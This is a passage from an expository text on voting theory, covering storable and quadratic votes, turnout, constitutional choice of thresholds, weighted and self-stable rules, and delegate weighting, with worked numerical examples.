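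Suppose five members vote on two proposals. Each has one vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to use on either. Three members would gain 1 each from the first proposal and 5 each from the second. The other two would lose 5 each from the first and 1 each from the second. Everyone uses the bonus vote on the proposal where they have more at stake. The first proposal fails by four votes to three, and the second passes by six votes to two. Under majority rule both would pass, even though the first has a total gain of −7.

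Storable votes can also help a group that would otherwise lose every vote. Suppose the 60 Reds and 40 Blues have ten decisions to make, and each member has one vote on every decision and one bonus vote. If the Blues all use their bonus votes on the same decision, they have 80 votes on it. The Reds have 60 plus any bonus votes they use on it, so the Blues win unless at least 20 Reds use theirs. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) concludes that such a system can increase the power of minorities without lowering the total gain.

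Working out the best way to spread votes over several decisions is hard, but this may not matter much in practice. In laboratory experiments, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that participants cast more votes when they cared more. The numbers of votes differed from the theoretical predictions, but the total gains were very close to the predicted ones.

In a large electorate, a voter with several bonus votes does best to put them all on one issue if preferences are independent. A community can therefore give everyone a regular vote on each issue and a single bonus vote. Alessandra Casella and Andrew Gelman showed theoretically that this raises the expected total gain compared with majority rule under several assumptions about how preferences are distributed. People become more likely to win on the issue that matters most to them and lose a little influence over the rest.

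### An experiment with four Californian propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez tested both methods on real political questions. They recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The questions were four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. One would allow bilingual classes in public schools again, and another would make police check the immigration status of anyone who committed an infraction and report undocumented immigrants. A third would make teachers wait five years instead of two before they could get tenure, and the fourth would require a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

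Participants said how they would vote on each of the four propositions, then divided 100 points among them by importance. Casella and Sanchez then randomly assigned them to one of the two methods. After they removed people who had not completed the survey properly, 306 remained in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic group. Each person in the storable-votes group received one bonus vote. Those in the quadratic group could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or a single vote with a weight of 2. The total weight therefore fell from 4 to 2 as people concentrated their votes. This is a simplified form of the squared price. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposition that passed.

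Storable votes and quadratic voting both produced the same four results as majority voting. The vote on the immigration proposition was the closest. In the storable-votes group it failed by 129 to 125 under majority voting and by 181 to 170 with the bonus votes. But its supporters had given it 4,340 points and its opponents 3,468, so by this measure majority voting and storable votes both made the wrong decision. In the quadratic group, where its opponents had slightly more points, it failed by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 with the weighted votes.

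Because one election per group is weak evidence of how the methods usually perform, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group's participants and calculated the results. They measured welfare by adding up the points of the people on the winning side of each proposition. On their scale, 0 percent is the welfare expected from tossing a coin for each proposition, and 100 percent is the welfare when the side with more points always wins. The table gives averages over several assumptions about how people use their votes. The last two rows combine both groups so that the methods are compared on the same preferences.

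| Simulated elections | Welfare under majority voting | Welfare under the new method | Elections with at least one minority win | Share of those in which welfare fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes, own group | 71% | 85% | 35% | 11% |
| Quadratic voting, own group | 94% | 98% | 30% | 31% |
| Storable votes, both groups | 89% | 94% | 18% | 14% |
| Quadratic voting, both groups | 89% | 97% | 34% | 13% |

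Storable votes and quadratic voting both did better than majority voting on average, but the differences in welfare were not statistically significant. The results were worse with the votes that participants actually cast, where storable votes recovered 29 percent of the welfare that majority voting had missed and quadratic voting recovered 64 percent. In simulations where the minority won at least once, welfare fell in 28 percent of cases with storable votes and 36 percent with quadratic voting.

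One reason is that people didn't always use their votes well. Only 74 percent of the storable-votes group put the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40 percent chose the single heavy vote, although it was the best choice for only 24 percent.

The experiment also couldn't fully test whether the methods pick the option with the larger total gain. Everyone had 100 points, so someone who hardly cared about any of the four propositions counted as much as someone whose family might face deportation.

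### More weight for those who lost last time

A community could give more weight to those who lost the previous vote, instead of asking members how much they care. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, study a committee that votes on two unrelated projects. The first vote follows majority rule. In the second, members who lost the first keep a full vote, while those who won have a vote worth α, a number from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 gives majority rule again, and setting it to 0 leaves the second decision entirely to the losers of the first.

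Suppose five members vote on a project that would give them gains of 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6, and α is 0.6. If everyone votes honestly, the project passes by four votes to one. In the second round, the four winners have 0.6 votes each and the loser has a full vote. But if the first member voted against the project, it would still pass by three votes to two, and that member would keep a full vote for the second round.

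Biard and colleagues show that in equilibrium just enough supporters vote honestly to pass the first project, and the rest pretend to oppose it. If 17 members of a committee of 21 support a project, 11 vote for it and the other 6 vote against it. Ten members then have a full vote in the second round, though only four of them opposed the first project. Biard and colleagues assume that all members know one another's first-round gains. Without that knowledge, too many supporters might pretend to oppose the project, and it would fail even though most members wanted it.

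The scheme makes repeated losses slightly less common. In a committee of 21, a member who lost the first round has a 41.2 percent chance of losing the second under majority rule, and a 37.7 percent chance if only the first-round losers vote. In a committee of 101, the chance falls only from 46.0 to 44.4 percent.

Reducing the weight of some members' votes in the second round does not raise the expected total gain if members care only about their own results. Biard and colleagues assume that second-round gains are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and don't depend on the first round. Whether a member lost the first vote is therefore unrelated to how much they have at stake in the second, and a full vote for everyone is already the best choice. In a committee of 21, any weight α from about 0.86 to 1 gives the same expected total, so a small reduction does no harm. The case for a lower weight is stronger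 if members dislike seeing others lose twice, because Biard and colleagues find that the scheme then does better than majority rule for a wider range of weights.

### When people can stay at home

When voting is voluntary, people with little at stake often stay home, so ordinary majority voting may already reflect strength of preference. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, argue that in large elections this effect is exactly strong enough for the majority to choose the option with the largest total gain.

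Suppose 90 percent of people would gain 1 if candidate A won, and the other 10 percent would gain 12 if candidate B won. For every 100 people, the total gain is 90 from A and 120 from B. Under compulsory voting, A would win by nine to one. The argument that B wins when voting is voluntary has four steps:

1. People vote if their gain, multiplied by the chance that their vote will change the result, is greater than their cost of voting. If costs are evenly spread, someone's probability of voting is proportional to that product.
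2. The ratio of B's votes to A's votes is therefore 120/90, or 1.33, multiplied by the ratio of the two sides' chances of changing the result with one more vote.
3. An extra vote is more likely to matter to the side that is behind, because that side is more likely to be exactly one vote short.
4. Suppose B were behind. An extra vote for B would then be more likely to matter than one for A, so both factors in step 2 would be greater than 1. B would then have more votes than A, which contradicts the assumption that B was behind.

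B must therefore be expected to get more votes than A. Since A is behind, an extra vote is more likely to matter for A, so B's lead is smaller than 1.33 to 1. B has a ninth as many supporters as A, so they must vote at between 9 and 12 times the rate of A's supporters.

In a large election, this lead makes B's victory almost certain. As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls towards zero, but the number of voters keeps rising, so random variation matters less. The result also no longer requires voting costs to be evenly spread, because only people with costs close to zero still vote, and almost any distribution is roughly even over such a small range.

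Krishna and Morgan find that no other threshold has this property. If A needs two thirds of the votes, it wins only if its supporters have more than four times as much at stake in total as B's supporters. The requirement doubles once because A needs twice as many votes as B. It doubles again because each vote for B offsets two votes for A. When the result is close, a vote for B is therefore about twice as likely to matter, which gives B's supporters twice as much reason to vote.

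The published article makes a narrower claim than the draft. Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow for much more uncertainty about the size of the electorate, and prove that majority rule leads to the total-gain choice only under certain conditions on the distributions of electorate size, values and costs. They show that the other candidate can win when these conditions don't hold.

Faravelli and Man (2020), in *Generalized majority rules*, question how special majority rule is. If people already know how much support each side has, a range of thresholds does as well as majority rule in the limit. As the population grows, every voting rule eventually does worse than choosing the side that is expected to have more support, because people spend time and effort on voting but learn almost nothing new from the result.

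Turnout can also be misleading if voting is harder for one side. If B's supporters live farther from the polling stations and voting takes them twice as much effort, they are half as likely to vote for a given gain. In the example, B's total of 120 then counts as 60 against A's 90, and A wins.

The most basic objection is that few people vote in order to change the result, as the argument assumes. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, report an estimate that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. A person who would gain $10,000 from the right result could therefore expect to gain about a sixtieth of a cent by voting. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in a few states and less than 1 in a billion in others, but turnout didn't vary nearly as much. Most people probably vote out of duty or habit, or because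 others will know whether they did.

Krishna and Morgan's effect all but disappears once many people vote out of habit. If 60 percent of each side does so, A wins by nine to one. One more vote then has almost no chance of changing the result, so having a lot at stake gives people almost no reason to vote.

Kaplow and Kominers show that if people's reasons for voting are unrelated to their preferences, the people who vote are representative of the population, however low turnout is. Majority rule then gives the same result as compulsory voting. If the two are related, voters' preferences can differ from the population's in any way. Turnout partly reflects strength of preference if people feel a stronger duty to vote when they care more. But if people vote mainly because they enjoy supporting a candidate who shares their views, those with extreme preferences may stay at home when both candidates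 are moderate, even if they have the most at stake.

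## Choosing a rule before the proposals are known

On the day of a vote, people tend to favour whichever rule gives them the result they want. When the five households decide whether to raise their fund from 2 to 4, the one at 13 has good reason to want the gains added up, while the three that would lose would rather count votes. If they had picked a rule years earlier, before anyone knew what proposals would come, nobody would have had a side to favour. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this earlier choice of a rule the subject of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) and called it the constitutional stage.

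### Two costs of a voting rule

Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* is about how many members should have to agree before a group acts. It takes the viewpoint of one member, who expects two kinds of cost.

The member will lose from some decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock call these losses external costs. They are largest when any single person can commit the group. If anyone in a town can order repairs to their own street at public expense, the town will spend too much on streets. The losses shrink as more people have to agree, and they vanish under unanimity, because the member can refuse any harmful proposal.

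The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It is small when few people have to agree, since the others can replace anyone who asks for too much. Near unanimity it rises steeply, because every member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs. Suppose a member of a group of ten expects these costs, in dollars a year:

| Votes required | Unwelcome decisions | Reaching agreement | Total |
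|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | **18** |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

This member would choose a rule of seven votes out of ten. If unwelcome decisions did three times as much harm, the total would be lowest at eight votes. A community should therefore use different rules for different decisions, requiring more votes where a decision could ruin someone. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns that let an owner change the permitted use of a plot only if nearly all the neighbours agree.

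Simple majority would be special in this argument only if one of the two costs changed abruptly at one half, and Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to expect that.

The rule affects the outcome only to the extent that compensating the losers is too costly or members won't accept such bargains. In an example from a later chapter, *The Structure of the Models*, 51 people would gain $100 each from a proposal and 49 would lose $100 each. Under a rule that requires 53 percent, the proposal fails and the community forgoes a net gain of $200. But if the winners can pay the losers $4,900, the proposal can pass even under unanimity, and the winners still have $200 left.

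### The best chance of getting your way

A rule can disappoint a member by rejecting a proposal the member supports or by adopting one the member opposes. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae calculated a member's chance of getting their way. He treated both disappointments as equally bad and assumed that each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. The table shows how often a member of a committee of five would get their way under these assumptions.

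| Votes required | When the member supports the proposal | When the member opposes it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 53% |
| 2 | 94% | 31% | 63% |
| 3 | 69% | 69% | **69%** |
| 4 | 31% | 94% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 100% | 53% |

Simple majority does best, and Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that this holds for a committee of any size. Unanimity protects members from every unwelcome change, but a change that one member wants passes only if the other four want it too.

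The advantage shrinks in larger groups. In a group of 101, each member gets their way about 54 percent of the time under majority rule, only slightly more often than with a coin flip.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) gives a short argument for the theorem. However the members split, following the larger side satisfies the most people, so majority rule satisfies the most members on average. If all members have the same prospects, each one's chance of being satisfied is that average divided by the size of the group, so majority rule maximizes that chance too.

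The argument doesn't require members to be equally likely to take either side. Suppose everyone in a community is 99 percent likely to oppose any change. They would all still choose simple majority over a rule that makes change harder, because if 60 members out of 100 did come to support a proposal, any one member would more likely be among the 60 than the 40.

The theorem does require equal stakes, under which majority rule and the total-gain rule give the same result. Rae set aside differences in intensity because they seemed theoretically intractable.

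### A threshold for unequal gains and losses

Some differences in intensity are predictable. People may lose more from an unwelcome change than they gain from a welcome one, for instance when changes put homes or jobs at risk. Suppose supporters of a proposal gain *g* on average and opponents lose *l* on average. If a share *p* of the community supports it, the average gain per member is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is positive when

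*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If each supporter gains *g* = 1 and each opponent loses *l* = 3, the community should accept a proposal only when more than three quarters of its members vote for it. With 12 members, eight votes in favour give a total gain of 8 − 12 = −4, nine give zero, and ten give 10 − 6 = +4.

The wrong threshold can leave a committee worse off than if it never changed anything. Suppose each member of a committee of five is equally likely to support or oppose each proposal, and that each supporter gains 1 if it passes and each opponent loses 3. The average total gain per proposal is +0.31 if four votes are required, +0.16 under unanimity, and −0.63 under simple majority.

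This formula looks like the one for a cautious planner who knows only the largest possible gain and loss, but here *g* and *l* are the averages that members expect. The formula therefore gives the highest total on average instead of limiting the worst mistake. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) describes a stronger property. If members have identical prospects and their gains are independent, no rule that treats members alike and gives them a reason to be honest can have a higher expected total, even if members can report how much they care.

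We can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how much more opponents would have to care than supporters for an existing threshold to be the best one. Under the Nice Treaty of 2000, a proposal in the Council of the European Union needed 73.9 percent of the weighted votes. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, calculate that this threshold would be best if opponents of change cared nearly three times as much as supporters. The 65 percent threshold in the EU's 2003 draft constitution would be best for a ratio of about 1.9.

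If supporters gain three times as much as opponents lose, the formula gives a threshold of one quarter. With a threshold that low, half of a community can adopt a change and the other half can then reverse it. Low thresholds work better for decisions that nobody can reverse or that don't exclude one another. The US Supreme Court, for example, agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to, and hearing one case doesn't prevent it from hearing another.

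### When a coin toss beats a narrow majority

The formula assumes that opponents' average loss doesn't depend on how many of them there are. But a plan that hurts only a few people may hurt them badly. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study what a community should do if its members expect this but don't know in advance which of two options will be the harmful one.

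They look for the best rule that is strategy-proof and treats members alike. Such a rule must ignore what members say about how strongly they feel and depend only on how many prefer each option. An extra vote for an option can never reduce its chance of winning. When neither option has an advantage beforehand, there is always a best rule that follows the majority if it is large enough and otherwise tosses a coin.

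Simple majority, which needs the coin only in a tie, is the best of these rules if members' gains are independent or *affiliated*. Affiliated means roughly that the more one member likes an option, the more likely others are to like it too. For example, if a military threat makes everyone want defence spending more, people who want it strongly can expect others to want it as well.

The coin does better in the following case. Three neighbours will have to choose between a north route and a south route for a path. They know that one route, compared with the other, will give each neighbour, independently, a 10 percent chance of gaining 3 and a 90 percent chance of losing 1, but they don't know which route that will be.

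Suppose the vote is two to one. Nine times out of ten, the lone voter has 3 at stake and the other two have 1 each, so letting the lone voter win raises the total by 1. One time in ten, the lone voter has 1 at stake and the other two have 3 each, so a win for the lone voter lowers the total by 5. On average, letting the lone voter win raises the total by 0.4.

A strategy-proof rule can't let the lone voter win, because members could then help a route by voting against it. The best strategy-proof rule follows the vote when all three agree and tosses a coin after every two-to-one vote. This rule has a higher expected total than simple majority, so all three neighbours would prefer it at the constitutional stage.

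A rule that lets the lone voter win would do better still if the neighbours were honest, and each has a reason to be honest if the others are. In this example, an honest vote gets a neighbour the result they want 82 percent of the time, and a false vote only 18 percent. But under this rule changing any one vote reverses the result, so one mistake is enough to produce the wrong result. Schmitz and Tröger call such a rule fragile.

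When members' gains are independent, they still agree that majority rule is best after each has learned their own preference. They may disagree if their preferences are closely linked. Suppose events push three members toward the same option, and each ends up preferring it 90 percent of the time. A member with a very weak preference can't tell which option the others were pushed toward. That member has a 41 percent chance of being outvoted two to one and only an 18 percent chance of being in a two-to-one majority, so they would rather toss a coin after a narrow vote. A member with a strong preference can often guess that the others share it, and prefers majority rule. Schmitz and Tröger find that in groups of three, no rule suits everyone once members prefer the option events favor more than about 79 percent of the time, so such groups can agree on a rule only before members learn their preferences.

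### Members who usually have more at stake

So far, we have assumed that all members have the same prospects. But in many communities, people know in advance that some decisions will matter more to some members than to others. In an academic department, for example, members who work in a candidate's field care more about the appointment than their colleagues do.

If the community knows each member's average stakes, it can turn them into voting weights. Suppose a member gains *a* on average from proposals they support and loses *b* on average from proposals they oppose. A proposal raises the expected total if the supporters' *a* values add up to more than the opponents' *b* values. Adding the supporters' *b* values to both sides makes the left side the sum of *a* + *b* over the supporters and the right side the sum of *b* over all members. Each member should therefore have a weight of *a*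 + *b*, and a proposal should pass if its supporters' weights add up to more than the sum of all the *b* values.

Consider three neighbours who share a lane. Ann lives at the far end and can reach her house no other way.

| Neighbour | Average gain when in favour | Average loss when against | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cora | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses add up to 8, so a proposal needs more than 8 of the 13 votes. It passes if Ann and at least one other neighbour vote for it, and fails otherwise. If Ben and Cora supported a proposal that Ann opposed, they would gain 3 between them and she would lose 5.

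Barberà and Jackson state the general principle that a vote should count for as much as it reveals about people's gains, so a vote unrelated to the interests it is supposed to represent should have no weight. Their result requires voters' preferences to be independent, because otherwise one person's vote would also be evidence about everyone else's gains.

Fixed weights suit a constitution, but they can be wrong for a particular decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want power to be proportional to stakes, consider weights that change with each pair of options. They prove that such votes rank all the options by total welfare, so cycles can't occur. Take the three friends whose preferences about hikes formed a cycle, and suppose their utilities are as follows:

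| Friend | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cora | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | 4 | 3 |

With equal votes, Ben and Cora choose the long hike over the short one. With weighted votes, Ann has 4 votes and they have 1 each, so the short hike wins. The short hike also beats the medium one 4 to 3, and the medium beats the long 3 to 2.

Many communities insist on one vote per member, however much each has at stake. *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli 2015) measures how much this reduces the total gain. Suppose three members are equally likely to take either side, and each gains or loses the same amount. The table shows how much the winning proposal's total exceeds the losing proposal's on average.

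| Stakes of the three members | Best weights | Equal votes | Loss from equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 4, ½, ½ | 4 | 2.5 | 38% |

Equal votes lose nothing under moderate inequality in this small group, because the member with a stake of 1 can still decide the outcome when the other two disagree. A loss appears when one member has more at stake than the others combined. Azrieli proves that if all members are equally likely to favour a given side, making stakes more unequal never reduces the loss from equal votes. The loss is also largest when opinion is evenly divided, because landslides give the same result under any reasonable weights. If some members are more likely than others to favour one side, greater inequality can reduce the loss.

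According to Azrieli and colleagues, a rule for two members cannot give more influence to the one with more at stake without treating the members differently by name. With three or more members, a rule sometimes can.

In their example, two homeowners would each gain 10 or lose 100 from a project, and a third would gain 1 or lose 1. Gains and losses are equally likely. If the association can only count votes, its best rule is unanimity, because a lone opponent would probably lose 100. The average total gain is then 21/8, or about 2.6. A rule that also accepts the project when two members report gains of 10 and the third reports a loss of 1 has an average total gain of 5.

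The third homeowner could block the project by claiming to lose 100 instead of 1. To prevent this lie, the rule also adopts the project when all three report a loss of 100. If the third homeowner lies, the project fails when the other two want it but passes when both would lose 100. Each case has a probability of one quarter, so lying doesn't change the chance that the project goes ahead.

No community is likely to adopt such a rule. It works only if the planner and the members know the exact probabilities, and it isn't strategy-proof. But it shows that independent gains don't guarantee that simple vote counts are superior unless members also have the same prospects.

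A group can also keep equal votes but limit who has one. In the example with stakes of 3, 1 and 1, giving a vote only to the first member raises the average total from 2.5 to 3. Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025), in *Optimal enfranchisement*, find that when members are alike in their opinions beforehand, a community maximizes the total by giving votes only to those with the highest stakes, and to fewer people the more concentrated the stakes are. If each member is more likely to favour one side than the other, there is a reason to include more people, because extra votes make the group more likely to pick the side that is usually better. Either way, the excluded members lose their say, which matters to anyone who defends equal votes as a fair procedure.

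### Gains and losses over many decisions

The total-gain rule can require large sacrifices in a single decision. Its defenders can answer, as defenders of majority rule do, that members who lose on one decision will gain on others.

Suppose a member's gain from each decision, compared with leaving things as they are, averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of 1. If the decisions are independent, the average total after *N* decisions is 0.2*N*, while the standard deviation grows only as the square root of *N* because gains and losses partly cancel out. After 25 decisions, the average and the standard deviation are both 5, so a member has a net loss only if their total is more than one standard deviation below average. If totals follow a bell curve, the chance of this is about 16 percent. After 100 decisions, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, and the chance of a net loss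 is about 2 percent.

This doesn't yet show that members should prefer the total-gain rule to majority rule, since they may also come out ahead under majority rule. Members need to compare their gains under the two rules, and the difference is usually smaller than the gains themselves because the rules agree on many decisions. Suppose the total-gain rule gives a member 0.05 more per decision on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that the member would have done better under majority rule is then 16 percent after 100 decisions and 2 percent after 400.

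As with majority rule, the argument also requires the decisions to be independent. If they come in groups of four that always affect a member in the same way, 100 decisions count as only 25 independent ones, and a member's chance of a net loss rises from 2 percent to 16 percent. Permanent minorities are the extreme case. If 80 percent of a community gain 0.35 per decision on average and the other 20 percent lose 0.4, the average across everyone is still 0.2.

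| Number of decisions | Chance of a net loss if all members have the same prospects | Majority group | Permanent minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 36% | 66% |
| 25 | 16% | 4% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

In a society where one group stays dominant, more decisions make a net loss more certain for the minority. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their theory has little relevance to such societies, because a group that expects to stay dominant has no self-interested reason to agree to equal participation. They think the theory can still apply to very diverse communities if people can move between groups, so that coalitions don't last.

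Members can also trade votes across decisions. In the earlier example, a majority rejects each of three proposals because each gives one member 5 and takes 1 from each of the other two. If Ann and Ben agree to support each other's proposals, both pass. Ann and Ben gain 4 each and Cora loses 2, so the total rises by 6. Trading can therefore bring majority rule closer to the total-gain rule, but it can also move it further away. If each proposal gave its winner only 1.5, Ann and Ben would still trade and gain 0.5 each, but Cora would lose 2, and the total would fall by 1.

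Some losses are too great for any series of decisions to make up. After 100 decisions with an average gain of 0.2, a typical member is 20 ahead, which doesn't cover a single loss of 50. Someone who loses a home in the first year may not be there for the later decisions. People choosing rules in experiments seem to share this worry. In the 1980s and 1990s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups of students agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income each of them would draw. Most groups chose to make the average income as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Hardly any chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. The students were choosing a principle for incomes, not a voting rule, but a community could also combine the total-gain rule with a guaranteed minimum.

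### What would members agree to?

Someone who might turn out to be any member, and who cares only about their average gain, would choose the total-gain rule, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. A community can follow this rule only if someone can estimate the gains. An engineer can work out how much flood damage a new wall would prevent at each house, but nobody can check how much each resident dislikes the look of the wall. The rule is most attractive when outsiders can estimate gains on a common scale, there are many unrelated decisions, no group loses repeatedly, and no single loss is ruinous.

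If nobody can verify gains, members would do better to agree on a count of votes, even if they prefer the total-gain rule in principle. Simple majority is the best count when the two sides usually have similar amounts at stake. The same reasoning favours the median when the decision is a point on a scale and everyone loses about the same amount for each unit of distance from their preferred point. A higher threshold is better when opponents of change predictably have more to lose than supporters have to gain. Weighted votes are better when particular members predictably have more at stake, although the community then has to agree on the weights. A group that expects to be a permanent minority should not accept any of these rules without guarantees, such as a veto or areas in which it decides alone.

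### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

A community that can choose its rule can also change it later. Barberà and Jackson call a rule *self-stable* if no other rule can win enough votes, under the existing rule, to replace it. They consider rules that require a fixed number of votes for change. In their model, members differ in how likely they are to support change but always have equal stakes.

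Members' preferences about thresholds are then single-peaked, and those who are more likely to support change want lower thresholds.

Suppose four members of a group of ten each have a 1 percent chance of supporting any given change, and the other six each have a 99 percent chance. The six want a threshold of four votes, because if exactly four members support a change, they are almost certainly all from the six, and each of the six has about a two-thirds chance of being among them. The four cautious members want a threshold of eight. Simple majority, which needs six votes, isn't self-stable here, because the six can vote to lower the threshold to four. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

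Some communities have no self-stable threshold. One example is a group of five in which three members each have a 50 percent chance of supporting change, one has a 37.5 percent chance and one has an 18.75 percent chance. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three members vote to lower it to 2. If it is 2, the other two have enough votes to raise it to 3. The other thresholds are also unstable.

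A community can avoid this by having a separate rule for changing the rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing the rule, is always self-stable in their model. The average member does best under simple majority, so any change makes at least one person worse off, and that person can block it. The more common combination of simple majority and a two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always self-stable. If 11 members of a group of 16 are very likely to support change and the other five are very unlikely to, the 11 have more than two thirds of the votes and can lower the threshold for ordinary decisions.

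A voting rule is least stable when changing it takes fewer votes than passing a proposal under it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but voters could change this requirement by simple majority. That year they lowered it to 55 percent with 53.4 percent of the vote, a share too small to pass a school bond under either requirement.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) allows the new rule to give members unequal votes, and its results are bleaker. In Rae's committee of five, each member gets their way 11 times out of 16 under simple majority. But any three members have enough votes to adopt a new rule under which only those three vote. Each of them would get their way 12 times out of 16, while the other two would get their way only 8 times out of 16.

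Gafni proves that if members are equally likely to take either side, and those who are indifferent to a change of rule might vote for it, only a dictatorship is sure to survive. If indifferent members always vote to keep the existing rule, two other kinds of rule also survive, whatever decisions the members jointly expect. One is majority rule among three members, and the other gives one member a veto but requires that member to have a partner's support. Majority rule survives because it takes two members to adopt a new rule, and any two who agree already get their way, so no new rule could make both better off.

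These members look only one step ahead. If they also consider what might replace the new rule, more rules survive. In groups of five, Gafni found by computer search that some of the additional rules produce a higher total gain than any that survive when members look only one step ahead. Simple majority also survives if the number of members is odd and changing the rule requires unanimity.

The total-gain rule passes the same test if members have the same expectations and report their gains honestly. It always picks the proposal with the largest total gain, so no other rule can have a higher expected total. The expected gains from replacing it therefore never add up to more than zero, and the rule rejects the change, even if a permanent minority argues for it at every meeting.

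Separate amendment rules protect a constitution only if people can't use the ordinary rule to get around them. Gafni doubts that such rules usually give this protection, because ordinary decisions cover budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and whoever controls those can make the amendment rule ineffective in practice.

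## Communities that decide through delegates

Large communities usually decide on proposals through elected delegates, often one for each district. Suppose each delegate takes the position of the median member of their district, and the assembly adopts the median of the delegates' positions. By Black's theorem, that position beats any other in a vote among the delegates, but it can lose a vote among the members.

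### The median of medians

Nine people live in three districts. In each of two districts, the members want payments of 1, 2 and 9, and in the third they want 8, 9 and 9. The delegates' positions are 2, 2 and 9, so the assembly chooses 2. The median of all nine members is 8, and five of the nine would vote for 8 over 2.

| Payment | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (median of the delegates) | 36 | 234 |
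| 5.56 (mean of the members) | 32.4 | **120** |
| 8 (median of the members) | **30** | 174 |

The assembly's choice does worst on both measures. The result also depends on how the districts are drawn. If the same nine people were divided into districts with members at 1, 1 and 2, at 2, 8 and 9, and at 9, 9 and 9, the delegates' positions would be 1, 8 and 9, and the assembly would choose 8.

If the districts have equal populations, at least a quarter of all members are at or below the outcome and at least a quarter are at or above it, which limits how unrepresentative the outcome can be. At least half of the districts have a median at or below the outcome, and at least half of the members in each of those districts are at or below that median. The same argument applies to members at or above the outcome. The group that sets the outcome can be nearly as small as a quarter of the community.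 With 101 districts of 101 people, 51 people in each of 51 districts can set the outcome, and they are 25.5 percent of the community.

### Equal influence for every citizen

The limit disappears when districts differ in size, because two tiny districts can outvote a huge one. The usual remedy is to give delegates different voting weights. The assembly then adopts the weighted median, which we find by ordering the delegates by position and adding their weights until the sum passes half the total.

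Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, look for weights that give every citizen the same influence before anyone knows which issues will come up. Their argument has three steps:

1. A citizen sets the delegate's position by being the median member of the district. In a district of *n* people, the chance of this is 1/*n*.
2. The delegate sets the outcome by being the weighted median of the assembly.
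3. The two events are independent, so a citizen's chance of setting the outcome is the delegate's chance divided by *n*. Citizens have equal influence when each delegate's chance is proportional to the district's population.

Measuring a person's influence by how far the median moves when they stay home leads to the same condition. If 99 people have positions drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the absence of someone below the median moves it up by 0.005 on average. With 199 people, the average shift is half as large.

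A delegate's chance of deciding depends on where their position is likely to be as well as on their weight, so weights proportional to population may not be enough. When there are many delegates, the weighted median almost always lies close to the centre of opinion, so a delegate who is often near the centre decides more often. Kurz and colleagues prove that, as the number of districts grows, each delegate's chance becomes proportional to their weight multiplied by the probability density of their position at the centre.

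Suppose all citizens' positions are independent draws from the same distribution. The standard deviation of a district's median is then inversely proportional to the square root of its population, so the delegate of a district four times as large is twice as likely to be close to the centre. That delegate needs four times the chance of deciding and already has twice the chance at equal weight, so twice the weight is enough. In general, weights should be proportional to the square root of population.

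The British scientist Lionel Penrose reached a square-root rule in 1946 for a different reason. He considered yes-or-no votes, in which a citizen decides the district's vote only if everyone else is evenly split. If votes are independent, the chance of this is about 8 percent among 101 voters and 4 percent among 401, so it halves when the population quadruples. When the options lie on a scale, quadrupling the population cuts a citizen's chance of setting the delegate's position to a quarter, but it also makes the delegate twice as likely to be near the centre, so the citizen's influence again halves. Kurz and colleagues found that these effects don't generally combine into a square root when there are more than two options but still a limited number.

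The square-root rule depends heavily on people's positions being independent of one another. Suppose people in the same district share an influence, such as a language or a local industry, that moves all their positions together. Individual differences average out in a larger population, but the shared influence does not. If positions follow bell curves and individual differences have a standard deviation of 1, we can calculate how much weight a district of 4 million needs compared with a district of 1 million.

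| Standard deviation of the shared influence | Weight of the larger district, relative to the smaller |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 2.9 |
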